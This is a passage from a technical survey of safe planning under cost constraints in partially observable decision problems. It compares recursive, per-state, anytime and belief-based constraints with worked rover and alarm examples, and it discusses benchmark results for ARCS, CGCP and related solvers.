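The LightDark result is more favorable. The number of runs over budget fell from ten to two, and the average reward fell by 2.3, well within the standard errors of about 7.5. The search also spent 63% of its simulations on the best first move, the largest safe step toward the light, up from 49%. The agent chose that step 82% of the time, up from 65%.

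Separate penalty weights did not improve results on Spillpoint, though ten runs are too few to detect a small difference. Stocco and colleagues explain that when the cost budget is zero, one high penalty weight is enough to discourage costly actions everywhere.

The method does not guarantee that the agent will stay within its budget if the search stops after a limited time. Each Lagrange multiplier also has to converge separately, and histories deep in the tree may get only a few simulations.

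### Removing unsafe actions from the estimates

Early in such a search, simulations that took an action that exceeds the cost limit can distort the estimates above it. Suppose three quarters of the cave simulations that passed through "rocky" entered tunnel A before its price rose. The simulations through "rocky" would have an average reward of 9, and driving up to the tunnels would seem to be worth $0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 12 = 10.5$. The search would then choose driving up to the tunnels over the safe course, although it is worth only 6 to a rover that stays out of tunnel A after "rocky".

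*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) corrects this by pruning unsafe actions and removing their contribution from the averages higher in the tree. The search can stop at any time and return an action that is safe according to the tree built so far. The method also works with continuous states, actions and observations, which ARCS does not handle. But it uses a probabilistic constraint on the agent's beliefs, so it would need changes to enforce a budget on expected total cost.

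This method is the closest to a newer RC-POMDP solver, as no dedicated successor to ARCS appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have made more progress where the agent sees the state. Gan and Mandal have a polynomial-time algorithm for near-optimal policies under cost limits that apply after every history, with a small tolerance on each limit. For hidden states, Zaccaria and colleagues still limit only the average cost measured from the start.

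## What the recursive constraint costs in reward

In the alarm example with a budget of 1, the recursive constraint lowers the agent's expected reward from 10 to 9.5. The loss of 0.5 is the probability of an alarm, 0.05, times the reward of 10 that the agent gives up by stopping. If the probability of an alarm were 0.005, the loss would be 0.05.

### Rare histories and common ones

The same calculation gives an upper limit on the loss in other problems. Take the best policy under the average budget and find the histories at which its expected total cost first exceeds $\hat{c}$. Suppose that after each of them the agent can switch to a lower-cost plan, and that these switches make the whole policy admissible. If the switch after history $h$ gives up $\Delta r(h)$ of reward, discounted to the first step, the best admissible policy earns at most

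$$\sum_h P(h)\,\Delta r(h)$$

less than the original one.

The actual loss can be smaller, because the planner may change what the agent does earlier. In the cave, switching from tunnel A to tunnel B after "rocky" gives up 12 in reward half the time, so the loss is at most 6. But a rover that must use tunnel B after "rocky" does better to take the safe course at the start, which earns 10 and makes the loss 2.

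The safe course has a cost of 5, the same as the average cost of entering tunnel A whatever the reading, so the rover gives up 2 units of reward without lowering its average cost. In return, its expected cost is 5 in every run, instead of 8 in half of them and 2 in the other half.

An average budget already limits how often an agent can take high-cost actions. If its expected total cost after a history is $m$ times the budget, it can reach that history in at most $1/m$ of runs. Ignoring an alarm has a cost of twelve times the budget, so the agent can do it in at most one run in twelve, even if the alarm sounds constantly. Ignoring it gains 10 in reward each time, so the recursive constraint can reduce expected reward by at most $10/12$, or about 0.83.

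Large losses are therefore more likely when a policy goes slightly over budget in many runs than when it goes far over in a few. In the cave, the cost after "rocky" is only 1.6 times the budget, and the rover incurs it half the time.

The loss can also be large when the budget is too small for ordinary histories. The table shows the best expected reward in the alarm example under each kind of constraint:

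| Budget | Average budget | Recursive constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 9.76 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 10 | 10 |

Proceeding after a "clear" reading costs 0.2. With an average budget of 0.1, the agent can do so about half the time and stop otherwise. Under the recursive constraint with the same budget, it can never proceed and earns nothing. Its reward jumps to 9.5 once the budget reaches 0.2 and stays there until the budget reaches 12, when the agent can also ignore alarms.

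### When no policy is admissible

Suppose that by the time the alarm sounds, some damage is inevitable, and even the lowest-cost response costs 3. An agent that proceeds after "clear" and chooses this response after an alarm has an expected cost of

$$0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 3 = 0.34,$$

about a third of the average budget of 1. Under the recursive constraint, however, no policy is admissible. The agent cannot prevent the alarm, and once it sounds, the expected cost is at least 3.

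After a "rocky" reading in the cave problem, the lowest-cost option is tunnel B, which costs 5. The safe course also costs 5, so if the budget fell from 5 to 4.9, no policy would be admissible under the recursive constraint. Under an average budget, the same cut would only lower the expected reward from 12 to 11.6, because the rover could enter tunnel A after either reading in 14 runs out of 15 and use tunnel B after "rocky" in the other one.

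Even if the alarm sounded only once in a billion runs, there would be no admissible policy as long as it still cost at least 3. The designer therefore has to know which observations are impossible and which are only very unlikely, and a model estimated from data may not be enough to tell them apart.

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, study a similar problem in which the agent sees the state but its model may be wrong. The agent must collect a minimum total of some useful quantity, and it tracks how much is still missing, much as an RC-POMDP agent tracks its remaining budget. It may take an action only if it can still reach the minimum from every next state possible under any model within a given distance of the original.

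The result depends on which distance between the two models is used. Under total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the models' probabilities, every state counts as a possible next state, however small the permitted error. Under the chi-squared distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a next state that is impossible in the original model remains impossible. A single hopeless state in the model could therefore rule out every action under total variation distance but none under the other two measures.

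Ganguly and Ghosh use this strict requirement only as a benchmark. Their method finds a policy that earns at least as much reward, within a small error, as any policy that meets the requirement, but the policy it finds has to reach the minimum only in expectation. They chose this benchmark because the best policy under the expected constraint is hard to compute.

### Better sensors, lower rewards

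Under the recursive constraint, a more accurate sensor can lower the reward that an admissible policy can earn, just as an agent can gain by skipping a reading. Suppose the cave rover's budget is raised to 6 and its sensor is right with probability $q$. After a "rocky" reading, the rover's belief that tunnel A is rocky is $q$, and entering has an expected cost of $10q$. If the sensor is right at most 60% of the time, this is within the budget, so the rover enters after either reading and earns 12. If the sensor is more accurate than that, the rover is not allowed to enter after "rocky", so it takes the safe course and earns 10. Under an average budget, it would earn 12 with any sensor.

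A similar effect appears in chance-constrained programming, which limits the probability of breaking a constraint. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example in which a noisy sample has a negative expected value and perfect information is worth even less. *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* disputed that this was a real dilemma. More than a decade later, *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* still described the value of information as difficult to explain within chance-constrained programming.

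### Benchmark results

Ho and colleagues compared solvers on the simplified cave problem, Tiger, RockSample and a larger cave problem called Tunnels. In Tunnels, the rover chooses among three tunnels that offer rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and are rocky with probability 0.8, 0.4 and 0, respectively. Its readings become more accurate as it nears the rocks. Driving over rocks and turning back both have a cost.

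Ho and colleagues gave ARCS 300 seconds to plan, and the same to CGCP, their version of Walraven and Spaan's method. They then ran each policy 1,000 times. Another version of CGCP replans before every action with its current belief and remaining budget. They ran this version only 100 times because it had 300 seconds for each action.

A run counts as a violation if the remaining budget ever falls below zero, whether or not the actual cost was high.

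| Problem | Budget | CGCP: violation rate | CGCP: reward | Replanning CGCP: violation rate | Replanning CGCP: reward | ARCS: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 5 | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| RockSample, 4 × 4 grid, 4 rocks | 1 | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.66 | 6.52 |
| RockSample, 5 × 5 grid, 7 rocks | 1 | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 1 | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 6.61 |
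| Tunnels, 80% accurate readings | 1 | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |

ARCS had no violations on any problem. CGCP had violations in 36% to 51% of runs, so the histories that took it over budget were common. On the 5 × 5 grid, the difference in reward was within sampling error, but on the other two grids and in Tunnels, ARCS earned 36% to 39% less than CGCP. Ho and colleagues conclude that the rewards of ARCS are generally competitive, which is fair for the 5 × 5 grid but not for the other three problems.

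The violation rate measures how often a policy goes over budget but not by how much. On the 4 × 4 grid, 51.2% of CGCP's runs had a cost above the budget of 1, so those runs alone must contribute more than 0.512 to the average cost. The measured average over all runs was also 0.512, so, allowing for sampling error, the violating runs can have exceeded the budget by only a few percent on average. In the cave, by contrast, every violating run has a cost of 8 against a budget of 5.

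### What counts as a violation

In the simplified cave and Tunnels, most of the cost represents damage, and CGCP behaves as feared under an average budget. In Tunnels, it entered tunnel A 51% of the time even after observing that the tunnel was rocky. However, both problems are small (5 and 53 states), and Ho and colleagues built both around the cave example.

RockSample is a less clear case. Ho and colleagues use the version by Lee and colleagues, which assigns a cost of 1 to any action with a negative reward, such as collecting a bad rock, and to each use of the rover's sensor to check a rock. A rover can therefore go over budget by being careful. If it checks a rock on its first step, it uses up its budget. It is then not allowed to collect that rock even if it is 97% sure that the rock is good, because the 3% chance that the rock is bad adds an expected cost of 0.03. Yet it could have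 collected the rock without checking, at an expected cost of 0.5 if good and bad were equally likely.

Waiting one step before checking makes the plan admissible, although it makes the rover no safer. With a discount factor of 0.95, the remaining budget grows to about 1.05 after a zero-cost first step. The check then leaves about 0.055, which is enough to collect a rock that the rover is 97% sure of. ARCS seems to have found a plan of this kind on the 5 × 5 grid. Its average cost was 0.950 with no measurable variation, and 0.950 is the discounted cost of using the sensor once, on the second step.

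In Tiger, only listening has a cost, and the danger from the tiger is a negative reward. An agent therefore goes over budget by listening too much, which is cautious behavior. With a budget of 3, CGCP had violations in 75% of runs and an average reward of −1.69, while ARCS had none and averaged −5.75. With a budget of 1.5, CGCP fell to −62.1 and ARCS to −75.1, because they could listen less and more often had to open a door without knowing enough.

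In the version of Tiger by Stocco and colleagues, a lower cost does mean the agent took fewer risks, because opening a door is what can take it over budget. The large drop in reward they found with separate weights on cost is therefore better evidence of how much caution reduces reward, although their search did not enforce the recursive constraint exactly.

Ho and colleagues also tested Tunnels with readings that were 95% accurate instead of 80%. CGCP's reward rose from 1.61 to 1.68, and its violation rate stayed at about 50%. ARCS's reward hardly changed, going from 1.03 to 1.01, but its average cost fell from 0.44 to 0.27.

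### How much of the gap comes from the search

The reward lost to the recursive constraint is the difference in reward between the best policies under each constraint. The difference between the two solvers' rewards may differ from this loss, because neither solver is guaranteed to find the best policy in 300 seconds. Both found it in the simplified cave, so the loss there is 2.

On the larger problems, ARCS may have missed better admissible policies. With a budget of 1,000 on the 5 × 5 grid, ARCS scored 15.3 and CGCP scored 24.0. That budget ruled out no policies, so the whole gap came from the search. But CGCP had 1,000 seconds to reach 24.0, and after 300 seconds it was no better than ARCS. CGCP may therefore have missed better policies with a budget of 1 as well, and the constraint's true effect on reward could be larger or smaller than the difference in the table.

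The results on the 11 × 11 grid suggest that ARCS missed an easy improvement on two of the smaller ones. On the 11 × 11 grid, both solvers drove the rover straight to the exit at no cost, for a reward of 5.99. This equals $10 \times 0.95^{10}$, the value of an exit reward of 10 on the eleventh step. If the rover also starts in the leftmost column of the other grids, driving straight to the exit gives the following rewards:

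| Grid | Straight to the exit | ARCS | CGCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 8.57 | 6.52 | 10.43 |
| 5 × 5 | 8.15 | 11.77 | 11.98 |
| 7 × 7 | 7.35 | 6.61 | 10.78 |

Driving straight to the exit is always admissible because it incurs no cost. On the 4 × 4 grid, the best admissible policy's reward would then be at most 1.9 below CGCP's, instead of the 3.9 that the benchmark shows. On the 7 × 7 grid, the gap would be at most 3.4 instead of 4.2.

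The standard errors imply that ARCS's reward on the 4 × 4 grid also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 10, compared with 4 for CGCP. ARCS's cost averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of about 0.5, which is consistent with the rover collecting a bad rock in about half the runs. The rover may have planned to collect a rock without checking it, which is admissible but risky.

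Ho and colleagues also tested their implementation of Kim and colleagues' method (CPBVI) and a deterministic version (CPBVI-D). In Tunnels with 80% accurate readings, both had violations in about 90% of runs and average costs of about 1.6, above even the average budget of 1. On the three larger RockSample grids, neither earned any reward. Ho and colleagues attribute the poor results on large problems to too little search, since they had to limit both methods to 30 sampled beliefs to finish in time.

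The figures for CPBVI-D are unreliable, because the paper's main results differ from those in its appendix. For Tiger with a budget of 3, the main results give an average reward of −9.49 and a violation rate of 9%, but the appendix gives −178 and no violations. For the 4 × 4 grid, the appendix reports no violations but an average cost of 3.08 against a budget of 1. These two figures cannot both be right, because a run without violations has a cost of at most 1. For CGCP and ARCS, the two sets of results agree apart from rounding.

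### Replanning does not remove the violations

Replanning lowered CGCP's average reward on four of the five problems in the table above. On the fifth, the 7 × 7 grid, its reward was 0.39 higher, but the standard error was 1.5, so the difference could easily be chance. The standard error of the violation rate was also about what ten runs would give, not 100.

Replanning ended the violations only in the simplified cave. It reduced them on the 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 grids and in Tunnels, but on the 4 × 4 grid it raised them from 51% to 78% and cut the reward from 10.43 to 1.66. In Tiger with a budget of 1.5, violations rose from 67% to 76%, and the average reward fell by 10.

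Replanning cannot guarantee that violations stop, because each new plan has to meet the remaining budget only on average and can again offset high costs after some observations with low costs after others. In the simplified cave, the rover makes only one decision after the reading and knows each tunnel's expected cost, so a new plan can average only over its own random choices. In a longer problem, each new plan is another chance to go over budget. For example, if every plan went over budget after 30% of the next observations, 76% of runs would have a violation within four steps.

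The lower rewards come partly from abandoning plans halfway, as the rover does in the simplified cave. On the 11 × 11 grid, the replanning version earned no reward, although a single plan was enough to reach the exit. Replanning also takes far more computing time. At 300 seconds per action, a ten-step run can take 50 minutes.

### Loosening a constraint that is too tight

A designer who finds that no policy is admissible, or that the best admissible one earns too little, can raise the budget. In the alarm example where even the lowest-cost response costs 3, a budget of 3 is just enough. But the higher limit also applies after "clear" readings. Suppose that after a "clear" reading the agent can take a shortcut that costs 2.5 and earns slightly more than proceeding normally. The shortcut would be inadmissible with a budget of 1, but with a budget of 3 the agent would take it in 95% of runs,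 raising its average cost from 0.34 to about 2.5.

The designer could prevent this by keeping the average budget at 1 and adding a recursive limit of 3. The agent could still offset costs between histories, but its expected total cost would not exceed 3 after any of them. However, under the average budget, the best policy may again have to randomise, and the right action after one observation may again depend on what the agent does after others. Gan and Mandal set a separate cost limit for each state, which would allow a higher limit only where the agent needs it.

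Raising the budget may also fail to increase the reward until it permits the action that the designer wanted to rule out. In the cave, the best admissible reward stays at 10 for any budget of at least 5 but below 8. At 8, it rises to 12, because the rover may again enter tunnel A after a "rocky" reading.

Another option is to exempt costs that the agent cannot avoid. Chong and colleagues propose this for Haviv's example, where half the runs enter a chain that breaks the limit whatever the agent does. In the alarm example, the designer would exempt the first 3 units of cost after an alarm. None of the lowest-cost response's cost would then count toward the budget of 1, but 9 of the 12 units for proceeding would, which is still far too many. The agent would choose the lowest-cost response after an alarm and proceed after "clear", which is probably what the designer wanted.

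A cost that is avoidable at the start can become unavoidable later. Suppose an agent must choose between two routes at the start. One earns 10 but has a 5% chance of an accident that costs 30, and the other earns 9 and always costs 0.5. After the accident, the 30 is unavoidable, so an exemption applied at that point would count the first route's cost as zero. The agent would then take that route, although its average cost of 1.5 exceeds even an average limit of 1. The exemption should therefore cover only costs that were already unavoidable at the start.

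Chong and colleagues briefly consider a version of Haviv's example in which the agent can influence the chance of entering the bad chain. They point out that a limit on total cost from the starting state would still be a poor test of the later choice between the other two chains, because that choice does not affect the bad one. The designer would need one limit for the decision at the start and another for the decision at $y$.

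A third option is to keep the limit and have the agent minimize expected cost whenever it cannot meet the limit. ARCS already does this for histories outside its search tree, and Ho and colleagues added the same rule to CPBVI for when the remaining budget is negative. The rule in effect raises the remaining budget $d(h)$ to the lowest expected cost achievable after $h$ whenever $d(h)$ is lower.

The rule must apply only when the agent had no admissible alternative earlier. Otherwise, a planner could count on it and deliberately choose actions that lead over budget. The rule also ignores reward. If one response to an alarm costs 3 and earns no reward, and another costs 3.1 and earns 8, the agent must choose the first.

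Minimizing expected cost can also bring back offsetting. With a budget below 5, the rule would apply to the earlier choice between an action that always costs 5 and a job that costs 0 or 8 with equal probability. The agent would start the job because its expected cost is 4, and half the time it would then face a cost of 8 instead of 5. A designer who cares about every history would have to minimize the highest expected cost the agent could face after any later observation, which here means choosing the action that costs 5.

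## Other ways to constrain every history

The recursive constraint counts every cost since the start against a single budget. An agent can therefore do little once it has used most of the budget, but can take one high-cost action late in the run if it has used none. Several other constraints also apply throughout the run, but they count different costs and allow different kinds of averaging.

### A cap set by the current state

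Gan and Mandal ignore past costs altogether. In their model, a *subprocess-constrained* Markov decision process, the agent sees the state, and the designer gives each state $s$ its own cap $\theta(s)$. If $s_h$ is the state at the end of history $h$, the policy must satisfy

$$V_C^{\pi}(h) \le \theta(s_h) \quad \text{for every history } h \text{ that } \pi \text{ can reach.}$$

The rest of the run must therefore be acceptable as a new run starting in the current state. One of their examples is an online service that should never enter a congested state with too many expected failures ahead, even if the expected number was acceptable at launch.

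With a cap of 5 in every state, the limit stays at 5 however long the agent goes without incurring any cost, whereas an unspent recursive budget grows because of discounting.

Past spending has no effect either. Suppose each round of a job costs 2.5 and the job ends after each round with probability 0.5. Ignoring discounting, the expected future cost at the start of any round is $2.5 + 0.5 \times 5 = 5$, so the agent can always continue. About one run in 500 lasts ten rounds or more and costs at least 25. Under a recursive constraint with a budget of 5, the agent would have to stop after two rounds. The caps allow long runs because short ones bring the average down, so some histories can still offset others. A designer could prevent this by adding a recursive budget for the whole run.

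The caps must also be low wherever offsetting would be dangerous. In the alarm example, a cap of 1 at the start and 12 after an alarm would let the agent ignore every alarm, since its expected cost from the start would be only 0.79.

Even with a cap of 1 everywhere, the agent can ignore some alarms by randomising. Proceeding after an alarm has an expected cost of 12, so an agent that proceeds after one alarm in twelve has an expected cost of 1. Its expected reward rises from 9.5 to 9.54. The recursive constraint rules this out because it applies once the agent has drawn the action, when the expected cost is the full 12. The caps never apply to that cost alone, because it is already in the past when the next history begins.

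This depends on when the cost falls. If it came one step after the decision to proceed, the agent would then be in a state with an expected future cost of 12, which is over the cap. It could therefore never proceed after an alarm, even with probability 1/12.

### Why the policy needs memory

Gan and Mandal give a small example in which the best action depends on more than the current state. The process starts in $s_1$ or $s_2$ with equal probability and moves to $s_3$, where the agent can earn 1 at a cost of 1 or do nothing. The run then ends. The cap is 0 in $s_1$ and 1 in $s_2$ and $s_3$.

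A memoryless policy, which chooses its action from the current state alone, can never take the reward, because taking it in $s_3$ with any positive probability would make the expected future cost from $s_1$ greater than zero. An agent that remembers where it started can take the reward after $s_2$ and do nothing after $s_1$, which gives an expected reward of $\gamma/2$.

A designer might accept this loss to get a simpler policy, but finding a good memoryless policy is NP-hard. An efficient method for finding one would also give an efficient way to solve every problem in the class NP, including many scheduling and packing problems. The problem remains NP-hard even if the policy may fall slightly short of the best reward and slightly exceed the caps.

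The proof turns logical formulas into decision problems. A formula consists of clauses such as "$x$ or $y$ or not $z$", and the question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies every clause. The process picks a clause at random, the agent picks one of the clause's three terms, and the process moves to that term's variable. There the agent can take a reward of 1 at a cost of 1, or do nothing.

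If the term was a plain $x$, the agent has already collected a reward, and another would exceed the cap. If the term was "not $x$", it has collected nothing yet and needs the final reward. A memoryless agent must act the same way in both cases, which amounts to declaring $x$ true or false. It earns the full reward only if its declarations satisfy every clause. An agent with memory can act differently after $x$ and after "not $x$", so it earns the full reward for any formula.

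Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, had faced a related difficulty in seeking a deterministic, memoryless policy that keeps the probability of failure within a fixed limit from every state. In their example, the agent can go left, towards failure, or right. It moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time and may later return to the same place. Each step reduces the reward by 1, which makes going left attractive because it ends the run sooner. The probability of failure must not exceed 0.85.

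If the agent's policy is to go right, going left once has a failure probability of 0.82, which looks acceptable. But if the agent goes left every time, the probability is 0.89. A simple learning algorithm then switches back to going right, which makes going left look acceptable again, so the algorithm never settles. Keeping earlier constraints in force fixes this, because an action that has failed a test stays ruled out. The final method tests the estimated probability of failure within one step, within two steps, and so on up to a chosen horizon.

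"Recursive" here describes how the constraints build up during the calculation. The limit itself does not count past costs, so the method is more a forerunner of the caps than of the recursive constraint of Ho and colleagues. Memory would also have helped in this example, because an agent that went left on its first visit and right on any later one would stay within the limit, at 0.82.

### Value-set iteration

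Gan and Mandal's method, *value-set iteration*, efficiently finds a near-optimal policy when the agent may use its history. For each state, it finds the set of all pairs of expected reward and expected cost that some policy can achieve from there without breaking a cap.

1. **Start with sets that are large enough.** Rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1 at each step, so no discounted total can be larger than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in either direction. A square of that size contains every achievable pair.
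2. **Recalculate each state's set.** A pair belongs in the new set if the agent can produce it by choosing probabilities for its actions now and, for each possible next state, a pair from that state's current set. The method then removes every pair whose cost is over the state's cap.
3. **Repeat until the sets stop changing.**

In the alarm example, the available (reward, cost) pairs after a "clear" reading range from $(0, 0)$ to $(10, 0.2)$. After an alarm, they would range from $(0, 0)$ to $(10, 12)$, but a cost cap of 1 lowers the upper end to $(0.83, 1)$. Averaging the best pair from each set, weighted by the probability of each reading, gives the best pair at the start, with a reward of $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 0.83 \approx 9.54$ and a cost of $0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 1 = 0.24$.

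The usual convergence proof for dynamic programming does not apply, because an update may not shrink the errors by a fixed factor. The process could also stop at the wrong answer, since sets that all start empty stay empty. Starting from the large squares avoids this. Each update can then only shrink the sets, and it never removes an achievable pair, so the sets converge to the correct ones.

They may take infinitely many iterations to do so, and their boundaries can become exponentially complicated. The practical version therefore rounds each set outwards to a grid after every update. Every iteration except the last removes at least one grid point, so the process ends.

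The agent's first target is the pair with the highest reward in the starting state's set. A linear program turns the target into probabilities for the actions and a new target for each action and next state. The agent draws an action, sees the next state and adopts the corresponding target. After an alarm, its target would be $(0.83, 1)$, which it meets by proceeding one time in twelve. The agent only needs to remember the two numbers in its target, however long the history is.

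For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and in the reciprocals of two tolerances the designer chooses. These limit how far the reward can fall below the best feasible reward and how far the expected cost after any history can exceed its cap. If the starting state's set is empty, no policy meets the caps exactly.

The grid can still be very large. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward tolerance of 0.1 and a cap tolerance of 0.2, it has about 64 million points for each state. The number of points also grows exponentially with the number of separate costs. The implementation therefore searches directly for the corners of each set. Gan and Mandal illustrate this search on a problem with 4 states and 5 actions, where it finished after 37 rounds.

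Hidden states are a larger obstacle. Beliefs could replace states, but the number of reachable beliefs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and the guarantee assumes a finite set of states. Value-set iteration is therefore not a polynomial-time replacement for ARCS.

### A limit on every actual run

McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, limit the cost that the agent actually incurs. If $c_i$ is the actual cost at step $i$, their *anytime constraint* requires

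$$P\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} c_i \le \hat{c} \;\text{ for every step } t\Big) = 1.$$

This resembles a sample-path constraint, but it applies to the running total at every step. The difference matters when costs can be negative, as when a car refuels. McMahan and Zhu write that "a car cannot run on expected or future gas". A car with a 50-litre tank cannot burn 60 litres and then buy 20, even though its net use would be only 40.

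The agent has to remember how much cost it has already incurred. Suppose the budget is 1, the first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second step offers a reward at a cost of 1. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the reward when that cost was 0, which is half the time, but an agent that doesn't remember it can never take the reward without risking exceeding the budget.

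As in an RC-POMDP, randomising never helps. McMahan and Zhu show that for every randomised policy, some deterministic policy achieves at least as much reward with a running total that is no higher at any step.

Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness, because this case includes the knapsack problem. At each step, the agent takes or leaves an item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. The best policy picks the most valuable set of items that fits the budget. The same argument applies to RC-POMDPs. When every cost is certain, the expected cost equals the actual cost, so the two constraints are equivalent once the rewards and weights are rescaled to cancel any discounting. Solving an RC-POMDP exactly is therefore NP-hard even when the state is fully observable. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets an anytime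 constraint is NP-hard.

Many problems are easier than this worst case. The method of McMahan and Zhu adds the running total of costs to the state and works forwards from the start, keeping only actions that cannot push the total over the budget, whatever cost comes up. It then solves the resulting problem without constraints. The amount of computation depends on how many different totals can occur. If all costs are small whole numbers, few totals are possible, but with arbitrary decimals the number can double at every step.

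In that case, the planner can round each cost down to a multiple of some small unit. Over 100 steps, a unit of 0.001 lets the agent go over budget by at most 0.1. The planner can keep the agent within the true budget by first lowering the budget by 0.1, but the reward may then fall sharply, since a small change in the budget can rule out a valuable action. In tests on knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the rounded method took two seconds for 100 steps, with an overshoot of at most 10%.

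An anytime constraint limits the cost of every possible outcome, however unlikely. In the alarm example, there is still a 1% chance of a fault that costs 20 after a "clear" reading, so with a budget of 1 the agent can never proceed and earns nothing. With a budget of 20, the agent always proceeds, even after an alarm, and earns 10, because the worst case is within the budget. No budget makes it proceed after "clear" and stop after an alarm, because the constraint doesn't depend on the probability of a fault.

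### Exempting a share of the observation histories

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, work with hidden states and apply their constraint to beliefs. The designer chooses a measure $\phi$ of how safe a belief is, such as the probability that a robot is clear of all obstacles. The constraint is

$$P\big(\phi(b) \ge \delta \text{ for every belief } b \text{ along the history}\big) \ge 1-\epsilon.$$

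The safety level $\delta$ applies to each belief, and $\epsilon$ is the share of observation histories on which the condition may fail.

Their criticism of the more common *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, is that it averages over future observations. In the alarm example, an agent that always proceeds meets a fault with probability

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.6 \approx 0.04.$$

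A 5% chance constraint imposed only at the start would therefore let it proceed after an alarm, when the probability of a fault is 60%. Some solvers also impose the constraint at later beliefs, which would prevent this.

Another version of the belief constraint limits the sum of a quantity along the history. If the quantity is the expected cost of each step, the limit is $\hat{c}$, and $\epsilon = 0$, then the total expected cost must be at most $\hat{c}$ on every history. This is the recursive constraint over the planning horizon.

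With a positive $\epsilon$, the constraint does not limit how bad the exempt histories can be. Alarms make up 5% of readings, so with $\epsilon = 0.05$ the agent may ignore all of them, whether the expected cost of proceeding is 12 or 1,200.

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Simplified Continuous High Dimensional Belief Space Planning with Adaptive Probabilistic Belief-dependent Constraints*, also turn the constraint into an objective. They look for the plan that maximizes the level its total return exceeds on at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of histories. This level is the *value at risk* used in finance. It has the same gap, because results in the remaining histories can get much worse without changing it.

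The measure $\phi$ can account for severity within a single belief. Two beliefs may give a robot the same probability of hitting an obstacle, although one involves a scrape and the other a head-on collision. Zhitnikov and Indelman suggest using the *conditional value at risk*, which averages the distance into the obstacle over the worst share of possible positions and therefore differs between the two beliefs. This protects the robot only on histories where the condition has to hold, so the designer has to set $\epsilon$ to zero to limit severity on every history.

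The planner checks the constraint on a sample of observation histories and can often stop early. With 100 histories and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it can accept a plan after 90 successes or reject it after 11 failures. With $\epsilon = 0$, it can discard an action after a single failure.

Sampling is least reliable for rare observations. A planner that samples 20 readings has a 36% chance of seeing no alarm. If an alarm then sounds during execution, the planner can plan again, but it may have no safe action left. The later tree search by Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore also tests the belief after each action and before the next observation. That belief averages over all possible observations, including those the planner did not sample. If its probability of safety is below $\delta$, at least one observation must lead to an unsafe belief. Passing the test does not rule out an unsafe belief, because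 the average can stay above $\delta$ when only a rare observation leads to one.

### Keeping a fallback within the budget

The constraints so far assume that the planner has a model of the world. An agent that learns by trial and error has to stay safe while its model is still poor. SOOPER, the method of Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, starts from a cautious fallback policy, which the designer obtains from a simulator or from recorded data. Before taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the agent checks whether

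$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \gamma^{\tau} c_\tau + \gamma^t\, \overline{Q}_C(s_t,a_t) < \hat{c}.$$

The sum is the actual cost so far, and $\overline{Q}_C$ is a deliberately high estimate of the expected cost of taking $a_t$ and then following the fallback. If the action fails the test, the agent follows the fallback instead.

The left-hand side is similar to $W(h_t) + \gamma^t V_C^{\pi}(h_t)$ in the recursive constraint, but it uses the future cost of the fallback instead of that of the agent's own policy. The agent can therefore try an action without knowing what it will do next, as long as switching to the fallback afterwards would still meet the cost limit.

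The SOOPER test also counts past costs differently, using actual costs where the recursive constraint uses expected ones. If a rover enters a tunnel at an expected cost of 2 and then discovers damage of 10, the recursive constraint counts 2. The SOOPER test would count the full 10, and with a budget of 5 the rover would follow the fallback from then on. Counting actual costs does not rule out the tunnel beforehand, because the rover has to pass the test only before each action. The test averages over what may happen next, whereas the recursive constraint has to hold after each possible observation.

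Because this constraint uses an average, an agent can satisfy it before every attempt at a risky action and still exceed the budget in expectation. Suppose the budget is 1 and the agent can repeat an experiment that has a 50% chance of causing damage with a cost of 1.9. The fallback is to stop, at zero cost. Before the first attempt, the left-hand side is $0.5 \times 1.9 = 0.95$, so the agent may go ahead. If nothing goes wrong, the actual cost is still zero, and the next attempt passes the same test. Ignoring discounting, an agent that continues until damage occurs has an expected cost of 1.9, nearly twice the budget. The recursive constraint would allow at most one attempt, because the 0.95 would still count against the budget even if nothing went wrong.

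Wendl and colleagues state a theorem that, with high probability, the test keeps the expected cost of every episode within the budget. The example seems to contradict this, and the theorem's assumptions (smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise and a fallback that meets the budget) don't appear to rule out such a case. Even if the theorem holds, it limits only an average over runs, so an agent could still exceed the budget after particular histories.

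SOOPER stayed within its limits in all the reported experiments. In simulation, Wendl and colleagues estimated the average cost from 128 runs at a time. They also trained a remote-controlled race car on a track with obstacles, repeating the experiment five times. By the end, the car earned about twice as much reward as the fallback. These results show that the average cost was low enough, but they don't show what happened after rare histories.

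In the alarm example, with stopping as the fallback, the agent behaves as it would under the recursive constraint. Proceeding after "clear" brings the left-hand side to 0.2, which is within the budget of 1. Proceeding after an alarm would bring it to 12, so the agent stops.

### What the agent can still offset

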